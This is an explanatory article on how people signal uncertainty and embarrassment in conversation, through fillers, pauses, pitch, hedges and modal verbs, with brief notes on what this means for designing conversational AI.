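# Markers of uncertainty and embarrassment in conversation, and their use by conversational AI

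## What people show when they are unsure or embarrassed

Markers of uncertainty and embarrassment are words, sounds and movements that let a listener infer that a speaker doubts what they are saying or feels awkward about a mistake. These markers, also called cues, need not be deliberate. In English they include pauses, "uh" and "um", phrases such as "I think", a rise in pitch at the end of a statement, eyebrow movements, smiles and laughter. Psychologists and linguists have studied them since the 1950s, in recorded conversation and in quiz-like experiments.

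A single quiz question can draw out most of the ways people show how sure they are of an answer. Swerts, Krahmer and colleagues (2003), in *Audiovisual cues to uncertainty*, asked people at Tilburg University who drew the pictures in *Jip en Janneke*, a famous Dutch children's book. One person immediately gave the correct answer, "Fiep Westendorp", and left the questioner no reason to ask again. Another gave the same name but said "uh" first and paused briefly in the middle of the surname, so a listener would gather that the speaker had to search for it. A third paused, then asked whether it wasn't Annie M.G. Schmidt. Schmidt actually wrote the text, but by phrasing the answer as a question, the speaker left the questioner to check it. A fourth said "no idea", so there was little point in waiting or offering a hint. The fifth began with "uh", named Westendorp as the writer, wondered aloud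 about the drawings and gave up. This speaker had thought of the right name but given her the wrong role, and a questioner who heard only the final "I don't know" would have missed how close the answer was.

Uncertainty, as shown in these replies, is a speaker's own appraisal that an error is likely. Embarrassment is an emotional reaction to an actual or feared lapse in front of other people, real or imagined. Becker, Doyle and Edwards (2022) make nearly the same distinction in *Embrace your incompetence! Designing appropriate CUI communication through an ecological approach* (a CUI is a conversational user interface, a system that people talk or type to). But they describe embarrassment as the emotional reaction to the appraisal of error, which links the two states more closely than they are linked in ordinary life.

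Someone who guesses at a hard quiz question is unsure but has nothing to be ashamed of. People can also be embarrassed without being unsure. American Scientist's *Embarrassment* gives the example of friends singing "Happy Birthday to You" to someone in a restaurant. Most people feel embarrassed by this, even though nobody has made an error and the attention is friendly, and theories of embarrassment disagree about why. An error can also embarrass a speaker who already knows the right answer. *Using uh and um in spontaneous speaking* (Clark and Fox Tree, 2002) reprints a case from the sociologist Erving Goffman in which a radio announcer gave the temperature as seventy-two degrees Celsius, begged the listeners' pardon, corrected it to seventeen, and joked that seventy-two would be a little warm. The announcer knew the right figure when making the joke, but still needed to repair their face,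 the public image that a person wants others to accept.

People are often unsure and embarrassed at the same time. In a British conversation that Clark and Fox Tree also quote, someone asks a man about rates of pay. He stalls, says a long "um" and then a long "uh", apologises, adds "I ought to know this", and finally says "I think" it is "about one fifty an hour". The "I think" expresses doubt about the figure, while the apology is for not having it ready when he ought to have.

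### Feeling of knowing and the three-step task

To find out which cues accompany doubt, experimenters need a measure of doubt that does not depend on how the speaker sounds. They usually use the feeling of knowing, a person's own rating of how likely they are to recognise the right answer to a question. Koriat (1995) gives examples of a weak and a strong feeling of knowing. People asked for Woody Allen's parents' telephone number can say at once that they have no idea, without searching their memory. They may be equally unable to recall a person's name, yet feel that it is on the tip of the tongue.

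Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, tested whether such feelings can be trusted. In two experiments, with 22 and 16 participants, people predicted whether they would recognise items that they could not recall, and their predictions were relatively accurate. Other researchers repeated the exercise with nonsense syllables, capital cities, entertainers and personal acquaintances. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) reviewed that work and described the standard finding as intermediate accuracy, meaning that the feeling helps predict what a person will recognise but is often wrong.

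In *How Do We Know That We Know?*, Koriat (1993) offered an explanation for this middling record. He argued that people cannot tell directly whether an answer is in memory. They try to retrieve it and infer how likely they are to know it from whatever comes to mind, such as a first letter, a related name or a wrong name. If that is right, the hesitation and the rating both come from the search, since speakers are silent while they search and base the rating on what they retrieve.

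Later experiments on speech use a three-step task that grew out of Hart's method. Krahmer and Swerts (2005) give the fullest description of this task in *How children and adults produce and perceive uncertainty in audiovisual speech*.

1. The participant answers a series of factual questions aloud. At Tilburg a camera filmed the replies while the experimenter sat behind a screen, so that no nod or frown could give anything away. A book token for the best score encouraged people to guess.
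2. The participant goes through the same questions again and, instead of answering, rates each one for feeling of knowing. Adults at Tilburg used a scale from 1 to 7.
3. The participant takes a multiple-choice test on the same questions. For the capital of Switzerland the options were Bern, Zurich, Geneva and Basel.

Participants are not told during the experiment which answers were right. The last step lets the experimenter check the ratings, which at Tilburg were fairly accurate. On a scale converted to run from 0 to 1, adults' ratings averaged 0.88 for questions on which they later picked the right option and 0.55 for those they got wrong. Ratings also varied with the replies in the first step, averaging 0.94 for correct answers, 0.70 for incorrect ones and 0.43 for non-answers such as "I don't know".

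### Smith and Clark's experiment

This line of research rests on a study that the psychologists Smith and Clark published in 1993. They asked each of 25 students 40 factual questions, one at a time and in a conversational setting, and then gave them the rating and the recognition test. Each correct answer was a single word, so the students had no sentence to plan, and a delay therefore points to trouble finding the answer. When asked in which sport teams compete for the Stanley Cup, one student was silent for 1.4 seconds, said "um", was silent for another second and said "hockey".

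When students had a weaker feeling of knowing, they took longer to give an answer but said "I don't know" sooner. They also ended more often on a rising pitch, used more fillers (audible hesitations such as "uh" and "um") and added more comments that would protect them if they were wrong. Some used hedges, phrases such as "I guess" that weaken a claim.

Students took much longer to answer when they said "um", but only slightly longer when they said "uh", than when they used no filler. Clark and Fox Tree report that the time from the end of the question to the start of the final answer averaged 2.23 seconds with no filler, 2.65 seconds with "uh" and 8.83 seconds with "um". The silence after the filler lasted 1.00 second for "uh" and 4.12 seconds for "um". They conclude that the students could estimate how long a search would take before it had succeeded. The averages don't show whether students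 chose "um" to announce a long wait or whether a hard search tends to bring out that sound. Researchers who regard "um" as a word and those who do not still disagree on this point.

### Why a doubtful answer resembles a hopeful "I don't know"

Doubt makes people slower to answer but quicker to say they don't know, because the delay depends on how long they search their memory. People who have the answer ready give it. People who have no trace of it stop looking almost immediately and say so, as when asked for the telephone number of Woody Allen's parents. Long searches happen when something suggests that the answer is there to find. Some end in an answer the speaker only half believes, and others in an "I don't know" from someone who would probably recognise the answer on a list. Both replies come late and show the same signs of effort. Krahmer and Swerts add that a quick "no idea" is in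 its way a confident reply, because the speaker is fairly certain of not knowing.

Their figures for adults show the reversal. Each number below is the average feeling of knowing, on the 0-to-1 scale, for replies with or without the cue.

| Reply | Cue | With the cue | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Filler | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Answer | Delay | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Non-answer | Filler | 0.71 | 0.37 |
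| Non-answer | Delay | 0.60 | 0.31 |

Speakers who say "um" before a name are less likely to feel sure of it, while those who say "um" before "I don't know" are more likely to be close to remembering the answer. Krahmer and Swerts counted how many of six cues appeared in each reply (filler, delay, high final pitch, eyebrow movement, smile and a marked facial expression), and the count correlated with feeling of knowing at −0.41 for answers and +0.69 for non-answers. The second figure is less certain because only 96 of the 800 adult replies were non-answers, and the comparison of non-answers with and without fillers is based on only nine speakers. Final pitch did not show the same reversal. Non-answers with and without a high ending had the same average feeling-of-knowing rating, perhaps because people seldom have reason to question their own report that they do not know something.

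The meaning of hesitation depends on the kind of reply it comes with. A teacher has some reason to offer a hint when a pupil struggles before saying "I don't know", and less reason when the pupil instantly says "no idea".

A recent experiment complicates the link with feeling of knowing. Yılmaz, Furman and colleagues (2025), in *Speech Disfluencies and Hand Gestures as Metacognitive Cues*, gave 50 Turkish speakers 40 general-knowledge questions, but asked for the feeling-of-knowing rating first, as soon as participants saw each question. Participants then saw four possible answers, thought aloud, chose one, and rated their confidence in the choice. Disfluencies (breaks in the flow of speech such as fillers, pauses, repetitions and restarts) were not related to the first rating and did not predict whether the choice was correct. Each increase of one standard deviation in disfluency was associated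 with a small drop in later confidence, about 0.08 points on a four-point scale.

This does not necessarily contradict Smith and Clark. About four fifths of the disfluencies that Yılmaz and colleagues counted were silences longer than a fifth of a second, so their result is more about pausing than about "um", and talking through four printed options is a different task from searching memory for a name. But the difference in the order of events matters. In the three-step task, people give their rating after they have tried to answer aloud, so some of what the older experiments measured as a feeling of knowing may be the speaker's memory of having struggled. The safer interpretation is that disfluency reflects how the search went, and reflects how much the person knew at the outset only insofar as that affected the search.

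### Showing doubt on purpose

Smith and Clark gave two motives for showing doubt rather than searching in silence and then stating the answer flatly. One is honesty towards the listener. Under the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quality, people in conversation should not say what they believe to be false, and a flat statement implies a certainty that the speaker may not have. The other is to save face, since people who turn out to be wrong look less foolish if they sounded doubtful. In a quiz both motives lead to the same behaviour, so we cannot tell them apart from the results above. They would lead to different behaviour where a speaker has something to gain by sounding sure.

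Both motives apply only if the speaker produces the cue for somebody. Clark and Fox Tree call such a cue a signal, which they define, after Grice, as an action by which one person means something for another. A symptom gives information without that intention. A listener can learn from either, but the speaker could withhold or fake only a signal. The psycholinguist Willem Levelt considered "uh" a symptom that shows the speaker has just run into trouble and otherwise does not seem to mean anything. "Isn't that Annie M.G. Schmidt?" is plainly a signal, because the speaker chose to phrase it as a question. A silence of 1.4 seconds before "um" may only be the time the search took.

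Some displays of uncertainty in ordinary talk are clearly deliberate. In a conversation transcribed in *Forgetfulness as an Interactive Resource* (1987), a man named Mike is describing a guest on Johnny Carson's television show when he stops, asks what the guy's name was, and suggests "Blake?" with rising pitch. Offering a name this way invites anyone present who knows it to confirm or correct it, so the group can deal with the forgetting together. Researchers had traditionally treated such moments as evidence of defective performance.

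Researchers can test whether fillers are signals by keeping the questions the same and changing the listener, since a mere symptom of searching for an answer should not depend on who is listening. In *Fillers as Signals* (2014), participants produced many more fillers when they answered a human partner than when they answered a computer. In a second experiment, the mere presence of another person accounted for only a small part of the difference. This supports the view that fillers are at least partly for the listener, though people may also speak to computers in a more clipped style for other reasons. Whether the listener is visible seems to matter less. Yılmaz and colleagues seated the experimenter face to face with half of their participants and behind a curtain for the rest, and the rate of disfluencies did not differ. In both arrangements, however, the experimenter was listening and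 stayed silent throughout.

A machine can produce fluent speech with none of these cues, even when the content is likely to be wrong. Becker and colleagues argue that users take the absence of doubt as a sign of competence, which is why research on human hesitation is relevant to the design of conversational AI.

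## Delays, filled pauses and rising pitch

In Levelt's model, which much of this research adopts, a speaker decides on a message, finds the words and grammar for it, and then pronounces them. People begin talking with only the first few words ready and prepare the rest as they go. If the next words aren't ready in time, they have to hesitate, either by stopping or by stretching what they are saying. In one conversation that Clark and Fox Tree studied, an interviewer asks a man named Alan about recent novels he has read. Alan answers with a simple sentence in three pieces. He says "I've", then a long "um", then "recently read", then another long "um", a pause and an "oh", and finally *Lord of the Flies*.

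Trouble at any stage of speaking can delay a speaker, and much of it is unrelated to doubt about a fact. In the same collection, one speaker breaks off a description to say "can't find the word". Another mentions going round to Jackie, says "uh" twice and changes the name to Pam. When Barb offers Connie vermouth, whisky or wine, Connie answers "uh, oh dear" because she has not made up her mind.

Fox Tree estimated in 1995 that disfluency affects about six in every hundred spoken words, counting fillers, repetitions and repairs but not silences. Yılmaz and colleagues, who included silences, found about 17 disfluencies per hundred words, of which about 14 were silences. Rates also vary widely between speakers. Among 65 British speakers in Clark and Fox Tree's material, fillers ranged from 1.2 to 88.5 per thousand words, with a median of 17.3. A single "um" is therefore more informative from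 someone who hardly ever says it than from someone who says it in every sentence.

Speakers are most disfluent where planning is hardest. Finlayson and Corley (2012), in *Disfluency in dialogue*, give as examples unfamiliar topics, the beginnings of long phrases, and words that are hard to predict from context. Clark and Fox Tree counted fillers by their position in the intonation unit, a stretch of speech under one melodic contour. Speakers produced 43 fillers per thousand opportunities at the boundary between units, 27 after the first word, and 13 later, when they had already chosen the message, grammar and melody.

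### "Uh" and "um" as words

Clark and Fox Tree argued in 2002 that "uh" and "um" are English words, which speakers plan and produce like any others. Linguists influenced by Noam Chomsky had treated such interruptions as errors of performance, outside language proper.

Their argument starts from the idea that people talk on two tracks at once, one about the topic and the other about the performance itself, with its delays, mistakes and repairs. For example, a British academic called Reynard gave an answer that amounted to "Mallet said he felt it would be a good thing if Oscar went", but he also said "I mean", "you know" and four "uh"s, and restarted several times. "I mean" is plainly English, but Reynard used it to comment on his own wording rather than to add anything about Mallet or Oscar.

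Clark and Fox Tree put "uh" and "um" on this second track, as interjections like "oh" and "ah", and gave each a fixed meaning. Speakers use "uh" to announce the start of what they expect to be a minor delay, and "um" to announce a major one. Whether a delay is minor or major depends on its position as well as its length. A one-second silence may go unnoticed between two clauses but is disruptive in the middle of one.

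According to Clark and Fox Tree, "uh" and "um" announce a delay, and listeners infer doubt only when it is the likeliest reason for delaying at that moment. After a quiz question, the likeliest reason is that the speaker cannot find the answer or is not sure of it. In other settings, the reason may have nothing to do with doubt. At the end of an interview about her application, a woman called Helen says "now I have to see the", adds a long "uh" and stops, and the interviewer supplies "Tutor to Women Students". Her "uh" invited him to take over, though other speakers use the same sound to keep their turn. Since words almost never have two opposite meanings, Clark and Fox Tree conclude that "uh" means neither. They also conclude that doubt is not part of the meaning of "um", although the *American Heritage Dictionary* defines it as an expression of "doubt or uncertainty".

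Their main evidence is the London–Lund corpus, a collection of British conversations recorded between 1961 and 1976. They used 170,000 words from 50 face-to-face conversations, mostly among academics, and left out the speakers who knew about the recording. The remaining speakers produced 3,904 fillers. They delayed further after 61% of their "um"s and 29% of their "uh"s, and the average pause was 0.68 of a beat after "um" and 0.25 after "uh". Delays came before 41% of "um"s and 34% of "uh"s, a much smaller difference, so the two fillers differ mainly in the delays that follow them. Wieling, Grieve and colleagues note that Swerts found a similar contrast in Dutch in 1998.

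Messages left on answering machines showed the same pattern, with pauses after 69% of "um"s and 33% of "uh"s. Nobody can interrupt such a message, so the older theory that speakers fill their pauses to stop others from interrupting cannot explain all fillers.

Clark and Fox Tree also looked at about 19,200 pauses to see which fillers came before them. The table gives the share of pauses that followed each filler.

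| Place of the pause | Length of the pause | After "uh" | After "um" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between intonation units | Shortest | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| Between intonation units | Longest | 1.3% | 4.4% |
| Within a unit | Shortest | 4.3% | 4.2% |
| Within a unit | Longest | 9.6% | 21.1% |

Within a unit, where pauses are most disruptive, speakers used a filler before the longest pauses far more often than before the shortest, and that filler was mostly "um". The hypothesis predicts this, but about seven in ten of the longest pauses still had no filler before them. Because speakers don't signal most of their trouble in speaking, a listener cannot take the absence of "um" to mean that a speaker is having none.

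### Are fillers only symptoms?

The main opposition comes from Corley and Stewart, who found little evidence in 2008 that speakers produce fillers intentionally or that fillers are words in the conventional sense. They accepted that listeners are highly sensitive to hesitation, as studies of reaction times, eye movements and brain activity had shown, but argued that this proves nothing about the speaker's intentions. Finlayson and Corley compared fillers to smoke: people can learn that smoke means fire without assuming that the smoke was meant as a signal. Similarly, "um" may come before long pauses only because serious trouble in planning causes both.

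Other critics questioned the pause measurements. The London–Lund corpus transcribers judged the length of pauses by ear, relative to the speaker's pace, and Clark and Fox Tree acknowledge that they were studying perceived pauses. O'Connell and Kowal (2005) measured the silences after fillers in six media interviews with Hillary Clinton. Most of her fillers had no silence after them, and the silences that did follow "uh" and "um" overlapped almost completely in length. O'Connell and Kowal concluded that the two sounds could not signal delays, let alone delays of different lengths. Mark Liberman revived the dispute in 2014 with *Um, there's timing information in Switchboard?*, a post about a large collection of American telephone calls.

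Clark and Fox Tree, in *On thee-yuh fillers uh and um*, replied that a filler is itself a delay, so a filler with no silence after it still counts. They also reanalysed the published Clinton figures and found an average silence of 340 milliseconds after "uh" and 420 after "um", a difference unlikely to be due to chance. In the telephone calls, Liberman found silence after 74% of "um"s and 49% of "uh"s.

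The contrast between the two fillers therefore appears in measured recordings, which answers the objection that it exists only in transcribers' perception. The objection about overlap is harder to dismiss, because the pauses after both fillers vary so widely that an average difference of 80 milliseconds, though real, is of little use for predicting how long any one pause will last. Counting the filler as part of the delay also makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy, because "um" has two sounds and takes longer to say than "uh" whatever the speaker expects. Counts of the two words also contain some error. Le Grézause (2017), in *Um and Uh, and the Expression of Stance in Conversational Speech*, found that the transcribers of the telephone calls heard "um" more reliably than "uh".

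Counting pauses cannot settle whether fillers are signals that speakers use to convey something or just symptoms of difficulty in planning speech, because fillers should be more frequent in either case when planning is harder. When the difficulty stays the same, their use should change with the setting or audience only if they are signals. If they are signals, people should also be able to hold them back.

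The evidence favours Clark and Fox Tree's view that speakers can control their use of "uh" and "um". They report that lecturers at Columbia University averaged 3.23 fillers a minute in lectures and 5.18 in interviews, although they paused more in the lectures. In an experiment, people who spoke in time to a metronome produced 2.06 fillers a minute, against 8.98 when they spoke freely, at the same overall rate of speech. People also say "uh" and "um" less as they get drunker, which would be unexpected if the sounds were just an involuntary result of difficulty in speaking.

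How speakers pronounce fillers is further evidence that they plan them. English speakers often join "uh" to the word before it, so that "but uh" becomes "bu-tuh" and "the uh" becomes "thee-yuh". Since "the" is usually pronounced "thuh", a speaker who says "thee-yuh" must have planned the "uh" before saying "the". These fillers therefore can't be involuntary sounds made when speakers can't find a word, though speakers could plan them without meaning to inform anyone.

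Finlayson and Corley directly tested the effect of an audience on disfluency. Twenty students at Edinburgh named pictures in a grid, once for a recording and once for a partner who had to lay out matching cards. The partner secretly worked for the experimenters, and a cover story led the students to think the tasks belonged to separate studies. Some pictures, such as a car, were easy to name, while others, such as a llama, had rarer names and several plausible ones. In a second experiment, 24 students did the same with blurred pictures. The table gives the share of pictures that students named disfluently.

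| Pictures | Alone | With a partner |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, clear | 9% | 9% |
| Hard, clear | 18% | 23% |
| Easy, blurred | 10% | 11% |
| Hard, blurred | 31% | 35% |

Difficulty had a large effect, and the small differences between the columns could be due to chance. Although the students didn't adapt their hesitations to their partner, they were certainly paying attention and did adapt their words. When the partner had used an unusual name for a clear picture, the students used it themselves 47% of the time, compared with 11% when they worked alone.

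This is the best evidence for the symptom view, but it is weaker for fillers than for disfluency in general. Only 82 of the 690 disfluencies in the two experiments were "uh" or "um", 39 when speakers were alone and 43 when they were with the partner. Finlayson and Corley also concede that people may signal out of habit even when alone, because most talk is conversation, and that this would make the signal view very hard to test.

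*Fillers as Signals* also found that the mere presence of another person explained little, even though people in its experiments used many more fillers with a human partner than with a computer. Both sets of findings are compatible with the idea that fillers depend on the kind of exchange people think they are having, and hardly at all on whether someone can hear them.

Some of the disagreement may come from lumping different disfluencies together. Nicholson, Eberhard and Scheutz compared turns that opened an exchange with turns that responded to one in a joint task, and found that fillers had an interpersonal role, while repairs came from difficulty. In a study that Finlayson and Corley discuss, Lake, Humphreys and Cardy found that adults with autism used fewer fillers than matched controls and more repetitions and silent pauses, and took this to mean that fillers are for the listener's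 benefit in a way that the other two are not. That would fit the signal view, though a difference between groups cannot prove what any speaker intended.

The most defensible position lies between the two camps. Planning trouble causes the delay, and speakers have some control, mostly without awareness, over whether they fill it with a sound like "um". The dispute affects whether fluent speech can be taken as a sign of little doubt. On a strict symptom view, someone who never says "um" has had little trouble. But if speakers can hold fillers back, a fluent speaker may have had as much trouble as anyone else without voicing it, as seems to have happened with the Columbia lecturers.

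### Fillers in people who know the answer

Fillers may signal that a speaker is having trouble, but they do not show how little the speaker knows. In *Speech disfluency and the structure of knowledge*, Schachter, Christenfeld and colleagues (1991) reasoned that people hesitate more when they have more ways to continue. Natural scientists have few choices of wording for their material, while a humanities lecturer can describe a poem or a painting in many ways. In lectures across ten disciplines, the researchers found the most fillers in the humanities and the fewest in the natural sciences. The difference largely disappeared when academics from the same fields gave interviews on general subjects. The humanities lecturers were therefore not simply more hesitant people, and they presumably knew their subjects as well as the scientists knew theirs.

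The picture-naming results fit this explanation. A speaker who hesitates before naming a picture of a llama may know what animal it is. But the hard pictures had more possible names, and those names were rarer, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of choosing between words from the effect of finding an uncommon one.

A speaker's role in the conversation also affects disfluency. Bortfeld and colleagues (2001) studied pairs in which one person, the director, described pictures so that the other could pick them out. Directors were more disfluent than their partners, and abstract shapes caused more disfluency than photographs of children. The director has more planning to do, regardless of what either person knows. Fillers did not follow quite the same pattern as repetitions and restarts, which again suggests that they are related to coordination between the two people. Kirjavainen and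 colleagues note that longer utterances contain more disfluencies of other kinds but not more fillers, so planning load cannot be the only cause of "uh" and "um".

People hesitate much less when they talk to computers than when they talk to other people. Oviatt (1995) found this in speech to a simulated service system, and also found that longer utterances contained more disfluencies. People may use fewer fillers with machines partly because short commands take less planning, and partly because they see no reason to account for a delay to a computer. In either case, a system that tries to detect doubt may get fewer cues from its users than a person would.

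### Hesitation, gesture and the speaker's own confidence

In an experiment by Yılmaz and colleagues, disfluency was associated with lower confidence after an answer but not with the feeling of knowing before it. The researchers suggest that participants may have heard themselves hesitate as they reasoned and become less confident in their answers as a result.

Hand gestures, by contrast, went with higher confidence afterwards. Participants gestured in 69% of trials, and an increase of one standard deviation in gesture went with a rise of about 0.07 points on the four-point confidence scale. The link was stronger when speech was more disfluent, with a rise of about 0.11 points in trials one standard deviation above average in disfluency. The overall link held for gestures that represented something, such as circles made with finger and thumb for a bee's eyes. Rhythmic hand movements and upturned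 palms went with higher confidence only when speech was disfluent.

Participants chose the correct answer in about 42% of trials, and they were no more likely to be right when they gestured more. Yılmaz and colleagues therefore call the added confidence an illusion. That may be too strong, because they observed gestures but did not control them. Thinking of a plausible line of reasoning may make people both gesture more and feel surer, without the gestures themselves adding any confidence.

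Participants who could not see the experimenter used 3.13 fillers per hundred words, compared with 2.16 for those who could, but speakers varied so much that this difference was not reliable. Gesture rates did not differ reliably either. Yılmaz and colleagues suspect that both conditions felt like monologues, because the experimenter never responded, even with a nod.

### Pitch, pace and loudness

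A speaker who uses no fillers can still sound unsure, because doubt also affects prosody (the melody, loudness, timing and voice quality of speech). Earlier research associated confident statements with a louder voice, faster speech and falling pitch at the end, and doubtful statements with a softer voice, slower speech and rising pitch at the end.

Much of this evidence came from actors asked to sound sure or unsure. Goupil and Aucouturier (2021), in *Distinct signatures of subjective confidence and objective accuracy in speech prosody*, object that people asked to perform a feeling tend to produce a stereotype of it. Recordings of real conversation have a different problem, because speakers may be trying to persuade or impress. Kimble and Seidel (1991) showed that confidence affects loudness and speech rate even without an audience, but they did not look at melody. Earlier work also had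 not separated how sure speakers were from whether they were right. Confidence and accuracy usually go together, so a voice that seems to express confidence might instead reflect accuracy.

Goupil and Aucouturier designed their experiment to pull these apart. Forty people in Paris did the following task alone, 256 times each.

1. A made-up word of two syllables, such as "bazin", appeared on a screen for 16 milliseconds.
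2. A pattern covered it after a delay of between 16 and 116 milliseconds. The shorter the delay, the harder it was to read the word.
3. Two similar words appeared, such as "bazin" and "bizan", and the participant said aloud which one had been there.
4. The participant rated how clearly they had seen the word, and then how confident they were in the answer, from 1 to 4.

The participants read their answers from the screen, so they did not have to retrieve a name or plan a sentence, and they had nobody to impress. Any effect of confidence in the 9,033 usable recordings of single words therefore had to come from how the participants pronounced them.

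Confidence still changed the pitch contour, which rose and then fell in confident answers but fell and then rose in doubtful ones. Average pitch did not differ, so a system that measures only average pitch would miss the cue. Doubtful speakers thus end on a rising pitch even when no one is there to confirm the answer. In conversation, they can also use the rise deliberately, for example to ask listeners to confirm a half-remembered name.

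Confident answers were also louder, but when Goupil and Aucouturier entered accuracy, confidence and the visibility of the word into one statistical model, only accuracy predicted loudness. Both accuracy and confidence affected pitch between roughly the first quarter and the middle of the spoken word, but only confidence affected it in the last quarter. The researchers compare this order with recordings of brain activity, in which traces of a decision appear several hundred milliseconds before traces of the person's evaluation of it.

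Pitch in the earlier part of the word was higher for right answers than for wrong ones, both among answers given with high confidence and among those given with low confidence. Pitch therefore contained information about accuracy that the confidence ratings did not. Goupil and Aucouturier take this to mean that speech reflects accuracy beyond what the speaker is aware of. Part of the effect may come from the coarseness of the four-point scale, since people who choose the same number may not be equally sure.

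To find out how much a machine could detect, they trained a simple program to compare the pitch, loudness and duration of each recording with those of recordings it already had. Its scores combine missed cases and false alarms, and guessing would give about 50%. The program scored 54.5% overall at telling right answers from wrong ones. It scored 60.2% when speakers had declared themselves fully confident and 54.6% at the next level of confidence, but did not do reliably better than chance at the two lower levels. It scored 56.3% at telling high confidence from low. These results show that the voice carries separate traces of being right and of feeling confident, but the scores are far too low for judging a single answer, at least from one isolated word.

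Speech rate gave the least dependable result. Confident words lasted slightly longer than doubtful ones, the reverse of what earlier studies had reported. Goupil and Aucouturier suggest that the relation between speed and confidence changes with the task, and that pace alone may not be a reliable guide. The pitch differences were larger in people who did the task well, so the weakest performers, whose errors a listener would most want to catch, gave the fewest vocal clues.

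## Hedges, modal verbs and tag questions

Speakers can also put their doubt into words. Suppose someone asks when a train leaves and gets the answer "The train leaves at six." The speaker could have weakened that answer in several ways, with different effects.

"The train leaves around six" is a looser claim than "The train leaves at six." It is still true if the train leaves at four minutes past, and the speaker may be completely sure of it. "I think the train leaves at six" makes the same claim about the train as the plain answer, but with less commitment. If the train leaves at half past, the speaker was wrong but had warned the listener. "The train might leave at six" means only that six is possible, and the speaker could add without contradiction that half past is more likely. With "The train leaves at six, doesn't it?" the speaker still makes the claim but asks the listener to confirm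 it.

In 1982, Prince, Frader and Bosk, who studied how doctors talk to one another, divided hedges into approximators, which make the content of a claim less precise, and shields, which lower the speaker's commitment to it. A doctor who uses the approximator "sort of" in "His feet were sort of blue" may have clearly seen feet that were not quite blue. In "I think his feet were blue", the shield "I think" signals that the doctor may be misremembering, but "blue" has its ordinary meaning. Paige, Soubki and colleagues note in *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives* (2024) that shields can also attribute the claim to someone else, as in "According to her estimates".

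The difference matters to a listener judging how likely an error is. A speaker who uses a shield warns directly that the claim may be wrong. An approximator makes the claim safer, because "around six" is harder to get wrong than "six", although a speaker may choose it because they don't remember the exact time.

Approximators can also mark a wording as provisional. In a task that Paige and colleagues describe, two people who could not see each other had to arrange matching sets of pictures. One speaker first described a picture as "a car, sort of silvery purple colored", and by the fifth round called it "the purple car". The speaker could see the car throughout, and dropped the "sort of" once the partners had settled on a description.

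Hedges are common in ordinary speech. According to van Elswyk's *Hedged testimony*, Prince and colleagues counted one about every fifteen seconds in some settings. Paige and colleagues found at least one hedge in about a quarter of the 5,508 lines transcribed from 63 spoken retellings of a Roadrunner cartoon.

### When "I think" is not a hedge

According to Van Elswyk's *Hedging in discourse*, people who make a plain statement signal that they know it to be true, and a shield such as "I think" suspends that signal. This explains why "I don't know, but the train leaves at six" sounds contradictory, while "I don't know, but I think the train leaves at six" is fine. It also explains why "How do you know?" is a natural challenge to the plain statement but an odd one to the hedged version, whose speaker never implied knowing.

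On this account, whether a phrase is a hedge depends on the question it answers. If someone asks when the train leaves, "I think it leaves at six" is a weakened answer. If someone asks "Do you think it leaves at six?", the same reply is a full answer, because the question was about the speaker's opinion. A speaker can also hedge without mentioning their own state of mind, by reporting someone else's belief. "Theresa thinks it leaves at six" is a weaker answer than "It leaves at six."

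Stress can also affect whether "I think" is a hedge. Paige and colleagues contrast "*I* think he'll win!", in which the speaker takes a side, with "I *think* he'll win?", which is a hedge. A transcript search for "I think" will count both.

### "Might", "must" and "would"

Modal verbs such as "might" and "must" are epistemic when speakers use them to say how likely something is, rather than what is allowed or required. In the standard analysis, "it might be raining" means that rain is compatible with what the speaker knows, and "it must be raining" means that what the speaker knows leaves no other possibility.

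By that definition "must" should be at least as strong as a plain statement, yet it often feels weaker. The linguist Lauri Karttunen pointed out this puzzle in 1972. Someone watching a downpour through the window can say "It is raining", but "It must be raining" would sound strange. Someone who sees people come in with wet rain gear can say either.

Von Fintel and Gillies (2021) argue in *Still going strong* that "must" expresses full certainty but also presupposes that the speaker has worked the conclusion out, rather than having direct information that settles it. They reject the explanation that "must" is weaker and that people therefore avoid it when they are in a position to say more. In their clearest example, a ball is in box A, B or C. Someone who knows that it is not in A or B can say "so it must be in C", and the conclusion is not tentative. They also point out that "It must be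 raining but perhaps it isn't" sounds contradictory. And a speaker who turns out to be wrong can't use "I only said it must be raining" as a defence, though "I only said it was probably raining" would be a fair one.

Daniel Lassiter, who defends the weaker meaning, found real sentences that seem to break the rule. In one, the writer describes an old Mustang whose speedometer shows 38,000 miles and says that "it must be 138,000, but I don't know for sure". Von Fintel and Gillies reply that the writer ignores remote possibilities in the first half of the sentence but considers them in the second. If asked whether it still *must* be 138,000, the writer would have to give up one half of the sentence. Goodhue, in *Must φ is felicitous only if φ is not known*, proposes instead that "must" is appropriate only when the speaker does not know the claim to be true, which again favours a weaker meaning.

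The reply about shifting possibilities is plausible, but it makes the strong view hard to refute with examples from real use. The two sides differ less for a listener than they seem to, because both accept that people who have seen something for themselves do not say that it must be so. So a listener who hears "must" has reason to ask what the speaker is relying on, even when the speaker sounds certain.

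"Would" can also soften a statement. In "I would say the train leaves at six", the speaker presents the claim as what they would say if pressed, which makes it slightly less direct. People use this conditional of politeness for guesses and for opinions they hold firmly ("I would say that's a mistake"). In French, the conditional can also attribute a claim to others. A newspaper that prints *le train partirait à six heures* is reporting that the train is said to leave at six, without vouching for it.

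### How likely is "probably"?

Speakers and listeners can have very different odds in mind for the same hedge. Sherman Kent, who headed the office that wrote national intelligence estimates for the US government, described a case in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*. In 1951 the office had called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, and was startled to learn that a senior State Department official had taken the phrase to mean much less. He then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

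Kent proposed fixed ranges, with "probable" at about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certain" at about 93%, give or take 6. It is harder to give a range for "might", because taken literally it excludes only the impossible.

Publishing a definition of a probability phrase does not ensure that readers interpret it as defined. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90%. In a 2014 study, David Budescu and colleagues gave sentences from the panel's reports to people in 24 countries, and the readers' estimates tended to be closer to 50% than the definitions allowed. A listener can usually tell that "almost certainly" is stronger than "probably", but cannot safely turn either into a number without knowing how the speaker uses it.

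### Tag questions

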